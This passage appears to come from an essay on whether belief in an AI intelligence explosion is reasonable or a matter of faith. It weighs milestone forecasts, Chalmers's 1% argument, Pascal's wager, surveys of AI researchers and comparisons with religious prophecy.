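The method works only if people choose the signs in advance, because almost any news can seem to confirm a scenario afterwards. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 which milestones would indicate a rapid acceleration. Some of their answers can now be compared with events:

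| Sign suggested in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Close: METR's June estimate for one model was at least 16 hours |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of correct code | Probably passed: Claude rewrote a program of about 535,000 lines |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Disputed: Anthropic's staff say 12 times, but METR found that the company's progress had only about doubled in speed |
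| AI's abilities become less uneven | Little sign of it |

A sign should raise anyone's credence in an intelligence explosion only to the extent that the sign is more likely if an explosion is coming than if it is not. Many people who doubt an explosion also expected AI to write long programs, so that milestone is weak evidence. A tenfold gain in research productivity would be much stronger evidence.

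Vinge also defended a little faith, arguing that without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. This may well be true, but it concerns whether faith is useful rather than whether it is accurate. If a hundred founders are each sure of success and five succeed, the public may be better off for their confidence even though 95 of them were wrong.

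### Chalmers's 1% argument

Two commentators on Chalmers's 2010 paper thought other subjects mattered more. McDermott was worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that there are enough people to think about all of these. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

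An invented budget shows what the argument assumes. Suppose that a hundred researchers cost 200,000 dollars each per year and work for ten years, for a total of 200 million dollars. Let *p* be the probability of a singularity, *c* the chance that the research prevents a disaster if there is one, and *B* the value of preventing it. The research is worth its cost if

*p* · *c* · *B* > 200 million dollars.

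If *p* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, *B* must be more than $20 trillion. The world economy produces that much in less than three months, and a badly handled singularity could easily cost more.

Someone can accept this argument and still think it 99% likely that a singularity won't happen, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

The doubtful number is *c*, since research might make no difference or even make things worse. Chalmers acknowledged that thinking about the issue might not improve the outcome much, but said that nobody could judge this without doing a good deal of thinking first. That is a good reason to start the research, though it becomes a weaker reason to continue if years of work produce nothing useful.

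### Pascal's wager and tiny probabilities

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and if not, they lose little. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief is the better bet no matter how weak the evidence is.

Bringsjord and his co-authors observe in a footnote that someone who accepts the wager may decide to believe a claim that is no more likely to be true than false, because not believing it could bring an infinite loss. They then set this kind of fideism aside.

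Unlike Pascal, Chalmers argues only that people should do research, which they can do without believing anything. His argument also depends on how large the probability is. If *p* in the budget above fell from 1% to one in a billion, *B* would have to exceed 200 million trillion dollars, and most people would conclude that the money was better spent elsewhere.

The reasoning turns into Pascal's wager when its defender responds to every lower probability by raising the stakes. The defender might say that superintelligence will determine whether trillions of future people ever live and, if that isn't enough, that these people will colonise the galaxy. Evidence then no longer matters, because no finding could lower the probability enough to change the decision.

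In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep increasing the promised reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good deal.

Critics of such reasoning also point out that tiny probabilities are impossible to estimate. An action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe may have a similar chance of causing one, and nobody can tell which chance is larger. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, because another god might punish people who bet on Pascal's God.

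One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But the risk of dying on a single car journey is much smaller than that, so a driver who applied this limit to each journey would never wear a seat belt. Small risks that recur can add up to a large one, so whether they fall below a fixed limit can depend on whether one counts them separately or together.

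A 1% chance of a singularity is well above Buffon's limit. On the figures above, the hundred researchers have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster, which is below the limit. If the credence in a singularity is 50%, their chance rises to one in 2,000. The objection to tiny probabilities therefore has little force against the singularity itself, but it can apply to a claim that one person's work or donation will save the world.

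High stakes can justify acting on a low credence, but they are no reason to raise it. Some of the philosophers Jackson discusses think that the threshold for outright belief also depends on the stakes. If the threshold rises with the stakes, the high stakes of the singularity make outright belief harder to justify, even though they make precautions easier to justify.

### What AI researchers say they believe

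The fideism charge also assumes that believers are confident. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which takes the possibility seriously, calls an explosion only "plausible but uncertain". Of the 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly predicted a singularity and about eleven more that were sympathetic.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar spread. Grace and colleagues presented some of their respondents with the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Within less than five years, according to this argument, the feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the first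 survey, in 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The respondents' average credence was about 43%, if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range. Only an eighth of them were confident enough to count as believers under a strict threshold.

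Later answers were much the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 54% of respondents chose "about even" or higher. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 9% of 299 respondents chose "quite likely" and 20% chose "likely". The combined share, 29%, was the same as in 2016, though AI had improved enormously in those seven years. Either researchers thought the improvement had little bearing on the argument, or new people with different views had entered the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another survey in 2024, whose results were still unpublished in October 2025.

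The question does not match the three premises closely. It assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so it leaves out the first premise and much of the second. It is about the speed of technological progress rather than AI++, and its five-year limit is much stricter than Chalmers's "decades". Answers depend heavily on the time allowed. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, but an 80% chance within 30 years.

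#### Company and university researchers

Field and colleagues learned more about people's reasons by interviewing 25 people, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine at universities. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even so, in 16 of the interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power.

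Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. University researchers more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas, though one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing the work of a PhD student.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the split. People in the companies had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement. Academics were used to being sceptical after decades of broken promises about AI, and one interviewee said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to take jobs at the companies, and that the companies want to impress investors.

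Experience inside a company is evidence, unlike self-selection or money, and it can justify a higher credence than an outsider should have. Both camps have social reasons for their views as well as good ones, so neither should take the agreement of close colleagues as much confirmation.

The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. They used Claude to classify each person's position for some of the counts.

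### The comparison with religion

Like Bringsjord and his co-authors, Diane Proudfoot compares the singularity with religion. Her chapter in the same volume, *Software Immortals*, examines a belief she calls techno-supernaturalism, which she attributes to Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. The belief is that people will live forever as software, and that superintelligent machines may even resurrect the dead by simulating them.

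Proudfoot compares Bostrom's writing with that of the medieval rabbi Maimonides. Maimonides wrote of a world to come in which souls exist without bodies, in a bliss that no living person can comprehend. Bostrom, in a fictional letter from the future, describes joys beyond human imagination. Proudfoot also says the reasoning relies on faith. Kurzweil, for example, holds that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could preserve. He concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him. This contradicts his theory, but he keeps it.

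*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) summarises Robert Geraci's earlier work on what he calls Apocalyptic AI. He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people are trapped in failing bodies, a glorious new world is coming, and they will enter it in a transformed state. The predictions also include a technological paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life, which corresponds to the thousand-year reign of Jesus before the final destruction.

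These similarities are a good reason for caution. People who fear death have a motive to believe that technology will abolish it, and Proudfoot cites psychological research on how this fear encourages belief in immortality. If a story appeals to people whether or not it is true, its popularity is weak evidence for it.

But Proudfoot says in a footnote that the psychological explanation does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, replying to her chapter, found the parallel with religion obvious, but he dismissed her arguments about personal identity as "analytic nitpicking" and thought that a person might survive the gradual replacement of body parts by electronics.

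The comparison also applies mainly to immortality and resurrection, which aren't part of the three premises. A person can accept all three and still expect a normal lifespan. A wish for paradise doesn't explain why so many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed regard automated AI research as a danger, although religious prophecies have always included disasters too.

A more useful comparison is how people respond to disappointment. Members of the Panacea Society in Bedford, England, expected Jesus to return and live with them. The last of them died in 2012 after waiting for most of her life. Believers in the singularity can also keep postponing the date, as Bringsjord complained. But 22 of the 25 interviews with AI researchers included a discussion of milestones or of evidence that would change the researcher's mind, and people who take such evidence seriously are not relying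 on faith.

### Whether later success can justify an earlier belief

Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote that believers in the singularity are fideists "regardless of what the future holds". They are right that a belief has to be judged by the evidence available at the time. If a dream makes someone certain that a lottery ticket will win, the certainty is unreasonable even if the ticket wins. For the same reason, people who gave the singularity a sensible credence will have been reasonable even if it never happens.

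When a predicted event happens, that is still some evidence about the forecaster. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. That result favours the 81% figure by a factor of 81/30, or 2.7, which is quite weak evidence because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. If the two groups had given the same probabilities to ten unrelated events and eight had happened, the factor would be about 200.

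A forecaster with a record like that probably had good evidence or good judgement, even if critics could see neither at the time. Some people in 2012 expected rapid progress because neural networks, which Bringsjord and his co-authors dismissed, were starting to win image recognition competitions. The later success of neural networks showed that the reason these people already had in 2012 was better than it looked.
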